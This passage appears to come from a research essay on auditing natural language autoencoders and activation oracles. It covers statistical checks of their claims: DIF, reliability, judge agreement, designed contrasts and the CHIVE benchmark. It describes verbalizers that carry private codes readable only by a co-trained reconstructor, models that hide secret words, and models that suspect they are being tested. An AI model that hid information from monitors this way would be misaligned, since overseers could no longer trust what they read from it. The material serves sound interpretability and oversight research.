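The most serious failure occurs when the matching score itself includes biased claims. Suppose each explanation makes one true claim and three claims that contain codes. For the co-trained reconstructor, every claim is grounded 80 percent of the time. For the independent reconstructor, the true claim is also grounded 80 percent of the time, but each coded claim is grounded only 10 percent of the time. The outcomes for different claims don't affect each other. The true claim has no DIF, and each coded claim has an odds ratio of 36.

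Matching on the total number of grounded claims makes the only sound claim look like the most biased of the four. When exactly one claim is grounded, it is the true claim 25 percent of the time for the co-trained reconstructor and 92 percent of the time for the independent one. The true claim's odds ratio appears to be 1 to 36 in favour of the independent reconstructor, while each code's odds ratio shrinks to about 13.

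Examiners deal with this by removing flagged items from the matching score and running the test again. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) treats this refinement as one of three main issues, along with flagging rules and minimum sample sizes. Refinement works when most items are sound. Here, removing the most strongly flagged claim first would discard the true one, so it is better to choose the matching claims by a separate criterion, such as whether the source text supports them.

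Small strata also make the estimate less precise. If each stratum of the constructed example had 10 cases per reconstructor instead of 50, with the same percentages, the odds ratio would still be 7.15, but its standard error on the logit scale would rise from 0.35 to 0.78. Class C would then require about 1.99 logits, and the false place claim, at 1.97, would drop to class B. A stratum adds zero to both sums if the claim is always grounded in it or if all its cases come from one reconstructor. Merging strata gives larger counts but can reintroduce impact. If "low" covers everything from zero to three grounded claims, the co-trained cases may cluster at three and the independent ones at zero.

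A comparison can be unfair even when the stratum has plenty of data. Holland and Thayer showed that a question that behaves identically in both groups will pass the Mantel-Haenszel test if the Rasch model holds and the matching score is suitable. But the Rasch model gives every item the same slope, which is clearly wrong for a list that mixes informative claims with filler. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) examines the conditions under which the two definitions agree.

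Finally, a large audit will produce false flags. If an analyst tests 200 claim types at the 5 percent level and none has DIF, about ten will still be significant. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, uses simulated exams to show that when only about 5 percent of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be errors. Stricter thresholds remove some of these errors but also miss real cases. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* compares three corrections for testing many items. The simplest correction in general use divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00025, and the false place claim would still be significant at that level.

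Another option is to test the flagged types again on new explanations. Of ten false flags, usually at most one would be significant again. The new explanations must come from different source texts, because explanations of the same passage tend to repeat the same mistakes.

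## Reliability: would the same claim and the same score come back?

A verbalizer picks its words partly at random, so it usually writes a different explanation when run again on the same activation. A second judge may also label the claims differently. Any figure in the response table could therefore change on a repeat, including those that separate an informative claim from filler. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. To estimate it, an auditor must first decide what a repeat should change.

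### What can change between two measurements

| Source of variation | What changes | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The verbalizer's wording for the same activation | Sample several explanations |
| Token position | The point in the text where the activation comes from | Explain several positions |
| Training run | The NLA's random seed or starting descriptions | Train the NLA again |
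| Claim extraction | Where one claim ends and the next begins | Use a second splitter |
| Judge | The verdict on each claim | Have a second judge label the same claims |
| Comparison activations | The texts from which a claim should tell the described one apart | Draw a new set |

Token position can matter a great deal. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) explained every token of their transcripts, which took 4.7 million explanations. Twelve of their models had learned to hide one of three secret words. The word appeared in the explanations at only 14 to 27 percent of positions, so an auditor who read one random position would usually miss it.

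The best position also depends on what the auditor is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations from the start of the assistant's turn included a secret word far more often than those from anywhere else. But when a model had made up a fact, explanations from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign of this suspicion in the explanations of tokens right next to those words.

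Retraining can change the claims while barely changing the reconstruction score. Verbalizers trained on Dingeto's synthetic stories with different seeds stated one detail correctly between 44 and 96 percent of the time, although a probe could always read that detail from the activation. The earlier experiment from Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gave a more extreme result. An NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, but hardly any of its claims were true.

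Lek and colleagues' reruns suggest that some scores change less than others when an NLA is retrained. For Qwen2.5-7B, the released NLA and the rerun scored 79.4 and 79.7 percent when a judge used their explanations to classify source texts. They scored 82.7 and 74.9 percent when the judge used the explanations to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The training data may also have differed, so the seed may not explain the whole gap.

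Bazzani and Mossing trained three seeds of each NLA variant and decided not to compare variants on their fabrication test because its results varied so much between seeds. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds, so a 95 percent interval for their mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. Bazzani and Mossing report narrower intervals because they resample only the evaluation items, though their graphs show each seed as a separate dot.

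Longer training may not solve this. A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into learned features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained these autoencoders for GPT-2 on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of features that almost never reappeared under a new seed fell early on, then levelled off above zero. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the claims of an NLA, partly because it would take so much compute. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

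### Test-retest correlation and the Spearman-Brown formula

The simplest check is the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between two repeated measurements. In a constructed example, an auditor samples two explanations for each of 100 activations and records whether each explanation describes the text as formal.

| | Second explanation mentions it | Second explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
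| First explanation mentions it | 35 | 15 |
| First explanation does not | 15 | 35 |

The two explanations match for 70 of the 100 activations, where chance alone would produce about 50 matches. The correlation is (35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / (50 × 50), or 0.40.

This figure is also a share of variance:

reliability = V(activation) / (V(activation) + V(error))

A yes-or-no score that is "yes" half the time has a variance of 0.25. Here, 0.10 of that comes from some activations consistently making the claim more likely than others do, and the other 0.15 comes from random sampling. The consistent differences therefore account for 0.10 / 0.25 of the variance, which is again 0.40.

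Averaging over several explanations shrinks the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* measurements from the reliability *r* of one:

r(k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With five samples and a single-sample reliability of 0.40, this is 2.0 / 2.6, or 0.77. Ten samples would give 0.87, and reaching 0.90 would take 14. The formula assumes the samples are equally good and their errors are independent.

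### Alpha and claims that never vary

Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of a total score from a single round of testing:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − ΣVᵢ / V(total))

There are *k* items, Vᵢ is the variance of item *i*, and V(total) is the variance of the sum. If the items vary together, V(total) is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is high. When every item is scored 0 or 1, Vᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of ones, and the formula is called KR-20.

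If the items are five sampled explanations, each scored for whether it calls the text formal, their variances add up to 1.25. The variance of the total score is 3.25, because each of the 20 ordered pairs of samples adds a covariance of 0.10. Alpha is then 5/4 × (1 − 1.25 / 3.25), or 0.77, which matches the Spearman-Brown result.

When the items are different claim types, alpha measures how far the claims rise and fall together. There is little reason to expect this, since a text about Korean history need not be formal, so a low alpha would be no reason to distrust the claims.

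None of these coefficients works for a claim that never varies. If every explanation includes the claim that the last phrase is unfinished, the claim comes back every time, but its variance is zero, so the reliability formula gives 0 / 0. Reliability measures how consistently a score separates activations, and a claim made about every activation doesn't separate them. As with the item-rest correlation, the auditor should record that the claim never varied.

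Activation Oracles show the same pattern. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of their content. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's answers were presumably very repeatable, but it was right only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. The activation did contain useful information, because when the researchers ranked cases by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" instead of using the final answers, a random positive case outranked a random negative one 83 percent of the time.

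Claims that appear in almost every explanation cause a related problem. If a verbalizer wrote the remark about the unfinished phrase in 90 percent of explanations, at random, regardless of the activation, two explanations of the same activation would still both include it or both omit it 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). That match rate is higher than the 70 percent for the claim about formality, but the remark's reliability would be zero.

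### A generalizability study shows what to repeat

A generalizability study measures several sources of error at once, whereas repeating the sampling alone measures only sampling error. The auditor varies each source in a small pilot, estimates how much of the variance it contributes, and uses the results to plan the real audit.

Suppose a score is meant to show how strongly a text makes the model suspect it is being tested. A pilot might take 30 texts and explain four positions in each, three times per position, with two NLAs from different training runs and two judges. An analysis of variance then estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in scores. In the formality example, this would mean subtracting the variance due to sampling (0.15 / 5 = 0.03) from the variance of the five-sample averages (0.13), which leaves 0.10 for the activations.

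The made-up components below add up to 1.

| Component | Variance of a single reading |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between texts | 0.40 |
| Token position within a text | 0.32 |
| Sampling and anything unexplained | 0.15 |
| Training runs ranking the texts differently | 0.08 |
| Judges ranking the texts differently | 0.05 |

Averaging divides each error by the number of times the audit repeats its source:

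reliability = V(text) / (V(text) + V(position)/nₚ + V(run)/nᵣ + V(judge)/nⱼ + V(sampling)/(nₚ·nᵣ·nₛ))

Here nₚ is the number of positions, nᵣ the number of NLAs, nⱼ the number of judges, and nₛ the number of samples per position and NLA.

| Plan for each text | Explanations | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, one judge | 1 | 0.40 |
| Five judges for the same explanation | 1 | 0.42 |
| Five samples at one position | 5 | 0.45 |
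| Five NLAs at one position | 5 | 0.49 |
| One sample at each of five positions | 5 | 0.64 |
| One sample at each of 20 positions | 20 | 0.72 |
| Two NLAs at each of ten positions | 20 | 0.76 |

Five samples at one position give a reliability of only 0.45, well below the 0.77 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the single-sample reliability of 0.40. Spreading the same number of samples over five positions gives 0.64. With one NLA and one judge, adding positions cannot raise reliability above 0.75, because 0.13 of the error never shrinks.

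What counts as error depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. An auditor who only wants to predict what a particular released NLA will write can treat that NLA's particular tendencies as part of the signal. The 0.08 for training runs then moves into the numerator, and five positions give a reliability of 0.77. A conclusion about the target model should also hold for a retrained NLA, so in that case the 0.08 is error.

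When an auditor draws comparison activations from a new random set of web texts, a claim's discrimination changes slightly by chance, and a larger set reduces the change. Switching from random texts to close matches changes what discrimination measures, so averaging the two results would be a mistake.

The formulas also apply only to averages, and some studies combine readings differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of 50 explanations did. Under that rule, each additional reading raises the chance of a false alarm. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 100, independently of the others, 39 percent of transcripts that showed no such awareness would be flagged. The real error rate must have been much lower, because only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.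 The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare conditions.

### Agreement between judges

Two judges can agree often simply because both accept nearly everything. Suppose they label 100 claims and each marks 90 as supported.

| | Second judge: supported | Second judge: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: supported | 86 | 4 |
| First judge: not supported | 4 | 6 |

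They agree on 92 percent of the claims. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is 0.92. The chance agreement pₑ is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. It is much lower than 0.92 because, as the table shows, the second judge rejects only six of the ten claims that the first judge rejects. Rejected claims are the ones a fact-check is supposed to find.

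Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 97 percent agreement between two authors and the grader on 186 explanations, a figure that also needs adjusting for chance agreement. They do not report how many of the explanations showed awareness of a test, and kappa depends heavily on that number. Kappa would be 0.94 if half did, 0.83 if 10 percent did, and 0.48 if only 3 percent did. With 186 explanations, the agreement rate itself has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 93 to 99 percent.

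A separate grader scored reports from auditing agents. Two of the authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until it matched their judgments. They then froze the instructions and used the grader on all the runs. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but estimating its reliability would take new reports, because they tuned it to match their judgments on those 22.

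Running the same judge twice is also a weak test. Lek and colleagues set their judge's temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from its answers, so a second run would reproduce most of its labels, including the wrong ones. Comparing two judges from different model families is a better test, though both may still share a bias towards answering "supported".

Unreliable labels also make informative claims look weaker. If the errors in both measurements are random, the observed correlation is:

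r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

In the response table, the claim about Korean history had a correlation of 0.64 between assertion and truth. Suppose that is the correlation with perfect truth labels, and that a judge's labels have a reliability of 0.56. The observed correlation would then be 0.64 × √0.56, or 0.48. Averaging two such judges would raise it to 0.54. The correlation for the remark about the unfinished phrase would stay at zero, since random errors can't create one. A low correlation may therefore mean that the claim is filler or that the labels are unreliable, so the auditor should check the judges before discarding the claim.

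### How much an oracle's agreement with itself is worth

If repeated answers agree, the answer may be more likely to be right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with four oracles and models that had each learned to hide one of 20 words. The hidden word never appears in the text the model reads or writes, and a program can check the oracle's answer exactly. Each oracle answered 6,000 combinations of hidden word, prompt and question 20 times. The most common of the 20 answers counted as the oracle's answer, and its share of the 20 was the confidence.

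For comparison, the oracle was also asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The calibration error is calculated by grouping answers into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The ranking score is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Oracle | Correct answers | Calibration error: agreement | Calibration error: stated number | Ranking: agreement | Ranking: stated number |
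|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 5.7 points | 58.2 points | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 14.7 points | 75.3 points | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 17.7 points | 78.3 points | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 13.4 points | 56.2 points | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The accuracy column shows how often the most common of the 20 answers was correct. The oracles' stated confidence is useless as a guide to accuracy. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement among the sampled answers is a much better guide, and ten samples were nearly as good as 20.

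*Building Better Activation Oracles* used agreement as a filter on a similar task. Single answers were correct 46.6 percent of the time. Keeping only items on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent, but left only 19.4 percent of the items. The filter therefore left about 18 correct answers per 100 original items, compared with about 47 without it.

Agreement between repeated answers can't be read directly as the probability that an answer is correct, because it depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Lowering the temperature made the Gemma-2-9B oracle repeat itself more but barely changed its accuracy. At a temperature of 1.5, its accuracy was 21.4 percent and its calibration error was 5.4 points. At 0.3, its accuracy was 21.8 percent and its calibration error was 61.3 points.

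Torrielli and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few cases with known answers. Five hidden words were enough. An auditor could do the same for claims about a text's topic, but not for a claim such as "the model suspects a test", which has no known answer.

The consistent absence of a claim can also mislead, because the activation may contain information that repeated sampling doesn't bring out. In 44 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 answers contained the hidden word. When the oracle instead scored all 20 candidate words, it ranked the right one first in 23 to 30 percent of those same cases, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

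These results may not hold for an NLA's claims. Nearly all the oracles' wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", or no answer at all, and agreement on them was usually low. An NLA that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may repeat that error much more consistently.

### Recurrence across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar rule of thumb for NLAs. They explained the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim from the final explanation had appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more often true.

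Part of this pattern could come from broad claims being both more repetitive and more often true. In the same study, the source texts supported 64 percent of the claims about themes and 24 percent of those about details. If there were 100 claims of each kind, and 80 theme claims and 20 detail claims recurred regardless of whether they were true, 56 percent of the recurring claims would be true, compared with 32 percent of the others. Recurrence would seem to predict truth, but it wouldn't help readers decide which themes or which details to believe. Comparing the accuracy of recurring and non-recurring claims within each level of specificity would show how much of the pattern this explains.

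Filler passes this test easily, as the first section explained, and false details can recur too. Training rewards a verbalizer for using a private code consistently, since the reconstructor relies on it. If a false detail is part of such a code, more samples from the same NLA would repeat it. A retrained NLA might not, unless the error comes from something both NLAs share, such as the base model's associations with a dynasty.

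Neighbouring activations also share most of their content, because each encodes nearly the same preceding text. If the verbalizer's errors at ten neighbouring tokens have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging the ten readings is only as precise as averaging about 1.8 independent readings (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Readings from positions further apart would usually be better evidence, as long as both activations could contain the fact.

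Requiring a claim to recur at a majority of positions would reject some informative claims. In Torrielli and colleagues' study of token positions, the chat template and user message were identical for models hiding different words, and the prompts contained none of those words. There, explanations named the model's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The correct word identified the model even though at least three quarters of the explanations omitted it. The claim was credible because of the contrast with the other models, which a recurrence count for one text can't provide.

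### Claims from one explanation share their errors

One explanation gave three wrong names for the performer Jonn Hart. These could count as three false claims, but they probably all come from one failure to recover the name.

Such dependence can make alpha misleadingly high. Suppose a table has four claim types with equal variances and a correlation of 0.2 between any two, which gives an alpha of 0.50. If a finer splitter divides each claim into two that always appear together, such as "the text is about Joseon" and "the text is about a Korean dynasty", the table has eight items and alpha rises to 0.79. Every activation's total has doubled, so the scores contain the same information as before. The auditor can avoid this by merging claims that always occur together, or by estimating reliability from separately sampled explanations.

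The same problem makes margins of error too narrow. Suppose an auditor checks ten claims from each of 100 texts and finds that 80 percent of the 1,000 claims have support. If the claims were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 2.5 points. But if the verdicts on claims from the same text have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.3). The margin then grows to 4.8 points, the same as for about 270 independent claims.

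Resampling whole documents accounts for this without requiring an estimate of the correlation:

1. Draw 100 texts at random from the 100 in the sample, allowing repeats.
2. For each text drawn, keep all its positions, explanations, claims and labels together. If a text comes up twice, count all of them twice.
3. Recalculate the score, whether it is a support rate, a discrimination index or a kappa.
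4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Texts from the same book or website should stay together too, because their errors may be related. In the oracle experiment, 300 cases shared each hidden word, and accuracy differed by a factor of about ten between words. Torrielli and colleagues therefore resampled whole words. In a second version, they resampled words, prompts and questions at the same time, because different words shared the same prompts. In every resample, for all four oracles, scoring the candidate words separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did.

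Any data used to tune a confidence score should be split the same way. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction that turns agreement at a temperature of 1.0 into a probability. When they fitted it on a random half of the cases and tested it on the other half, which contained the same hidden words, the calibration error was 2.4 points. When they fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error was 9.4 points, higher than the 6.1 points without correction.

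## Comparing the methods on the same claims

The five methods often give conflicting results for the same claim. For example, the source text may support a claim that carries no information, or a reconstruction may depend on a false claim. These conflicts follow patterns that help identify the kind of claim.

### Seven kinds of claim

In the table below, "editing" means changing one claim and rescoring with the co-trained reconstructor. Unless noted otherwise, discrimination compares against random web texts and judges a claim by whether it is literally true. The DIF column compares a co-trained reconstructor with an independent one. The reliability column covers repeated readings of one text by the same NLA. No published study appears to have run all five methods on the same claims, so the entries are inferred from the definitions. An asterisk marks entries that a published measurement supports.

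| Kind of claim | Source check | Editing | Discrimination | DIF | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True filler: "the last phrase is unfinished" | Supported | Little change if deleted, perhaps more if flipped | About 0 | None | Recurs constantly, but the coefficient is undefined or near 0 |
| True theme: "concerns Joseon records" | Supported | Score drops unless other wording gives the theme away | High*, but 0 within one chronicle | None | Probably high |
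| True detail: "mentions King Jungjong" | Supported | Usually no clear drop* | High, even against close matches | None* | Often low, because many readings omit it* |
| False detail on the right theme: "refers to the Sillok" | Unsupported | Usually no clear drop* | 0 for the literal claim, positive for the theme | None if outsiders make the same association | Unknown |
| Private code: "at the market", for a story set in a forest | Contradicted | Score drops* | About 0 for the literal claim, perhaps high for what the code stands for | Flagged* | High within one NLA, probably low after retraining |
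| True claim stated twice | Supported, and counted twice unless merged | No drop for one edit, a large drop for both | Same as if stated once | None | Alpha too high if both count as items |
| Uncheckable: "the model suspects a test" | Not assessed | May drop | Needs groups that differ by design | Shows only whether both reconstructors use the wording | Could be anything |

The evidence on editing and DIF comes from Dingeto. The entries on editing details are from the audit of the released Qwen NLA, which did not report true and false claims separately. The other entries from Dingeto are based on synthetic stories. Denamganaï's lineups support the entry on themes, although they score whole explanations. The entry on how often true details recur is based on Torrielli and colleagues' search for hidden words at every token.

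Filler does well on the source check, and it seems stable because it recurs across explanations. Discrimination is the only method in the table that reliably exposes filler because, unlike the source check and stability, it involves a comparison with other texts.

True details score well on the source check and discrimination but poorly on editing and reliability. A king's name, for example, may score poorly on editing because it contributes little to a vector that mostly encodes the theme and the last few words, and on reliability because a verbalizer with room for four or five snippets often leaves it out. The claim is still just as true and specific when it does appear.

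The false Sillok claim fails the source check but can still indicate the right topic. In the first section's made-up counts, it appeared in 40 explanations, all of texts about the Joseon dynasty. Of the 160 explanations without it, 60 were of such texts. Its discrimination is therefore 1 − 60/160, or 0.63, when the criterion is the topic, and 0 when the criterion is the claim's literal truth. An auditor can use the claim as evidence that a passage is about the dynasty, but not that it mentions the annals.

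A private code also fails the source check, yet editing it lowers the score and repeated samples may keep producing it. Someone who took the drop in score as evidence of truth would therefore believe a false claim. Replacing the co-trained reconstructor with another model helps distinguish a private code from a false detail that other models can also interpret. Any model with knowledge of Korean history can connect the Sillok with the Joseon dynasty, but only the co-trained reconstructor has learned what a false "market" stands for.

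When an explanation states a true claim twice, editing and discrimination give conflicting results only because either statement can compensate for the loss of the other. Editing, DIF and reliability each produce a number for the uncheckable claim that the model suspects a test, but none of those numbers measures whether the claim is true.

The source check, which removes false details and codes, and discrimination, which removes filler, are enough for a reader who only wants to know what to believe about the text. Editing and DIF are useful for questions about the NLA, such as whether its reconstructions depend on false wording.

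### A decision procedure

The cheapest informative test is a count of how often the verbalizer makes each claim, so it makes sense to start there.

1. Count how often the claim appears for the activations of interest and for the comparison activations. If the rates are about equal, discount it. If it appears for every activation from the model under audit, try a second model before discounting it.
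2. If the source text can settle the claim, have a judge check it without seeing the explanation. If it concerns the model's reasoning, flag it and set up a designed contrast, as described below.
3. If the claim has support, label its truth for a sample of activations whose explanations omit it, and calculate its discrimination. Keep it if the result is clearly above zero. If it is zero only against close matches, keep the claim as a statement about the theme.
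4. If the claim lacks support, do not take it literally. Keep it as a label if it appears mainly for one known topic, and otherwise discard it.
5. If the reconstructor is available, mask each remaining claim and rescore. If masking a false claim lowers the score, flag it as a possible private code and repeat the test with an independent reconstructor. If masking a true claim changes nothing, mask all its restatements together.
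6. Before relying on a claim from one explanation, read several token positions. For a conclusion about the target model, also use a retrained NLA.

In the constructed table of 100 activations, this procedure keeps the claim about Korean history, which has a discrimination of 0.66, and discounts the claim about the unfinished phrase, which has a discrimination of 0. An auditor should also keep a true, discriminating claim even if it never affects the reconstruction. Step 5 can add a warning about a false claim, but its result is a poor reason to reject a true one.

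What the auditor gains from a kept claim depends on what else is available. Denamganaï proves that, for any fact *Y* that the source text settles, an explanation adds no information for someone who already has the text:

I(Y; explanation | source text) = 0

Such a person therefore can't learn anything new about the passage from the claim about Joseon records. At most, the claim is evidence that the model still represents the topic at that token, and a probe on the activation would test this more directly. The auditor can also use checked claims to judge how far to trust the same verbalizer on similar texts they haven't read.

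### Data, judges and access

The methods differ a lot in cost. Suppose an audit covers 100 explanations with ten claims each, which merge into 200 claim types.

| Method | What it needs besides the explanations | Judge's work | Reconstructor runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source check | Source texts | 1,000 verdicts | None |
| Masking each claim | Nothing | None | 1,100 |
| Flipping each claim | A model that writes the edits | 1,000 validity checks | 1,100 |
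| Discrimination | Source texts and comparison activations | 1,000 verdicts plus a sample of the 19,000 unasserted cells | None |
| DIF, using masking | Source texts and a second reconstructor | 1,000 verdicts, to find true claims for matching | 2,200 |
| Reliability, with five readings per text | The verbalizer and 400 more explanations | Extraction of about 4,000 more claims | None |
| Designed contrast | The target model and altered prompts | One verdict per explanation for each claim tested | None |

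The 1,100 runs consist of one for each original explanation and one for each masked claim. Masking seems to take little compute, but it requires access to the reconstructor, and a developer might release only the verbalizer or only the text it produces. Someone who has only the explanations and source texts can still run the source check and measure discrimination.

Sample size limits the audit more than the cost of running the judge does. With 1,000 claims in 200 types, each type appears five times on average, which is far too few for a DIF test. The types that appear often enough will mostly be themes and filler. For a rare detail, it is better to compare the claim with a set of close matches, because this works with a single explanation.

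### Designed contrasts for claims about reasoning

A designed contrast uses an experiment on the model to establish what no source text states, such as whether the model suspected a test or relied on a hint. For the hint, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong option, then ask it again without the hint. If the model picks the hinted option only when the hint is there, the hint caused the error. If it picks that option both times, the hint made no difference. In both cases, as in Denamganaï's hint experiment, the transcript with the hint also contains an answer that matches it.

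It is easy to compare the wrong groups of prompts. Suppose the explanations include the claim "the model is relying on the marked answer" for 40 of 100 prompts where a hint changed the answer, 35 of 100 where the hint did not change it, and none of 100 without a hint. Comparing the first group with the prompts without a hint gives a discrimination of 0.40, but this shows only that the verbalizer detects hints. Comparing the first group with the prompts where the hint did not change the answer tests the claim itself, and gives a discrimination of 0.05.

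Bazzani and Mossing ran a contrast of this kind on Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained 31 questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The model answered the last question five times with the square and five times without it. Bazzani and Mossing dropped questions on which fewer than four of the five answers agreed. This left two sets of 438 cases, matched on difficulty: one in which the square had caused the error and one in which it had not. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the explanation of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled examples from other cases, and estimated the probability that the square had influenced the answer.

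Scores on this test rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving. Giving activations from more layers and earlier positions to the verbalizer did not raise the scores, although it improved most of the other evaluations. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

That may be true of the position they read, but it doesn't seem to hold generally. In Denamganaï's hint experiment on another Qwen model, a linear probe applied just before the model wrote its answer could detect whether the hint had caused that answer. At the square, the model may not yet have read all the options. Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations revealed which type of hint the prompt contained, such as a professor's opinion or a note in the metadata. The type is plain in the transcript,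 yet no method that used the explanations closed more than 2 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Since the verbalizer had failed to report the hint at all, it could hardly have reported the hint's effect.

### A test on naturally occurring behaviour

Hints are artificial, and a tool might do better on behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a benchmark built mostly from real user conversations. A language-model agent looks for unexpected behaviour in 30 responses to the same prompt, then tries edits to the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

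Each test item is a claim that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, the researchers count an item as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. A second language model, the predictor, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the item is true. In one condition, it can also make up to five calls for NLA explanations, each covering up to 32 token positions.

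The explanations didn't help the predictors distinguish true items from false ones. The table shows how often each predictor gives a random true item a higher probability than a random false one, based on 1,294 items for Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Transcript and NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

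Activation Oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help either, and using more calls or more positions made no difference. The predictors did use what they read. With the NLA, Opus answered more often that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

In one case, Gemma answered a general question about streamers' goals by looking up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared only as a default value in the description of another tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The explanations described the model as listing famous streamers. Xqc is a famous streamer, so the description was on topic, but it led the predictor to conclude wrongly that the default didn't matter.

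Karvonen and colleagues also looked for the causal statements an auditor would want. Among 479 true items, the explanations that the predictor requested stated the cause explicitly for only three, or 0.6 percent. Weaker clues supporting the causal link appeared for 47 percent of the true items and 30 percent of the false ones, a discrimination of 0.17. But adding these clues to the prediction from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001. Because a claim can distinguish true items from false ones and still be redundant, the useful figure for an auditor who has the transcript is how much the claim improves the prediction made from it.

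The same comparison makes some of the NLA's best-known successes less impressive. Karvonen and colleagues took four of Anthropic's case studies, including the planned rhyme and the model that answered in Russian, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the NLA paper appeared, to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the cause the NLA had given was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. A plausible causal claim can therefore depend very little on information from the activation. The NLA's readings could still be correct, and evidence that picks out one of three plausible guesses would still be valuable.

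Most of the behaviours in the benchmark are simple, such as coding mistakes, and a state like an intention to deceive may leave a clearer trace in the activations. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader of activations would do on the benchmark. In a blog post of the same title, Karvonen and colleagues note that auditors usually make claims about what a model believed, and that detecting such a state can be useful in itself. But these claims often imply a counterfactual. "The model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it not held that view. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them.

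For a fair contrast on the claim "the model suspects a test", researchers could start with prompts that look equally artificial. They could then add a credible statement that the task is real, and separate the prompts where this changes the model's behaviour from those where it doesn't. If the claim appeared more often in explanations of the original versions of the prompts where behaviour changed, it would carry information about something that affects behaviour. That might not be suspicion, since the added statement could also change behaviour by raising the apparent stakes. The cost is modest, since a full CHIVE investigation used about $1.90 of calls to Claude, excluding the cost of running the target model.

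### Training and selecting on claim scores

A test that scores claims can also be used to train the verbalizer. When Dingeto rewarded grounded clauses, the reward rose, but an independent audit of single claims showed no improvement. At the middle threshold, 2.1 percent of claims were grounded before training, 2.5 percent after training on the best-scoring samples, and 2.0 percent after reinforcement learning.

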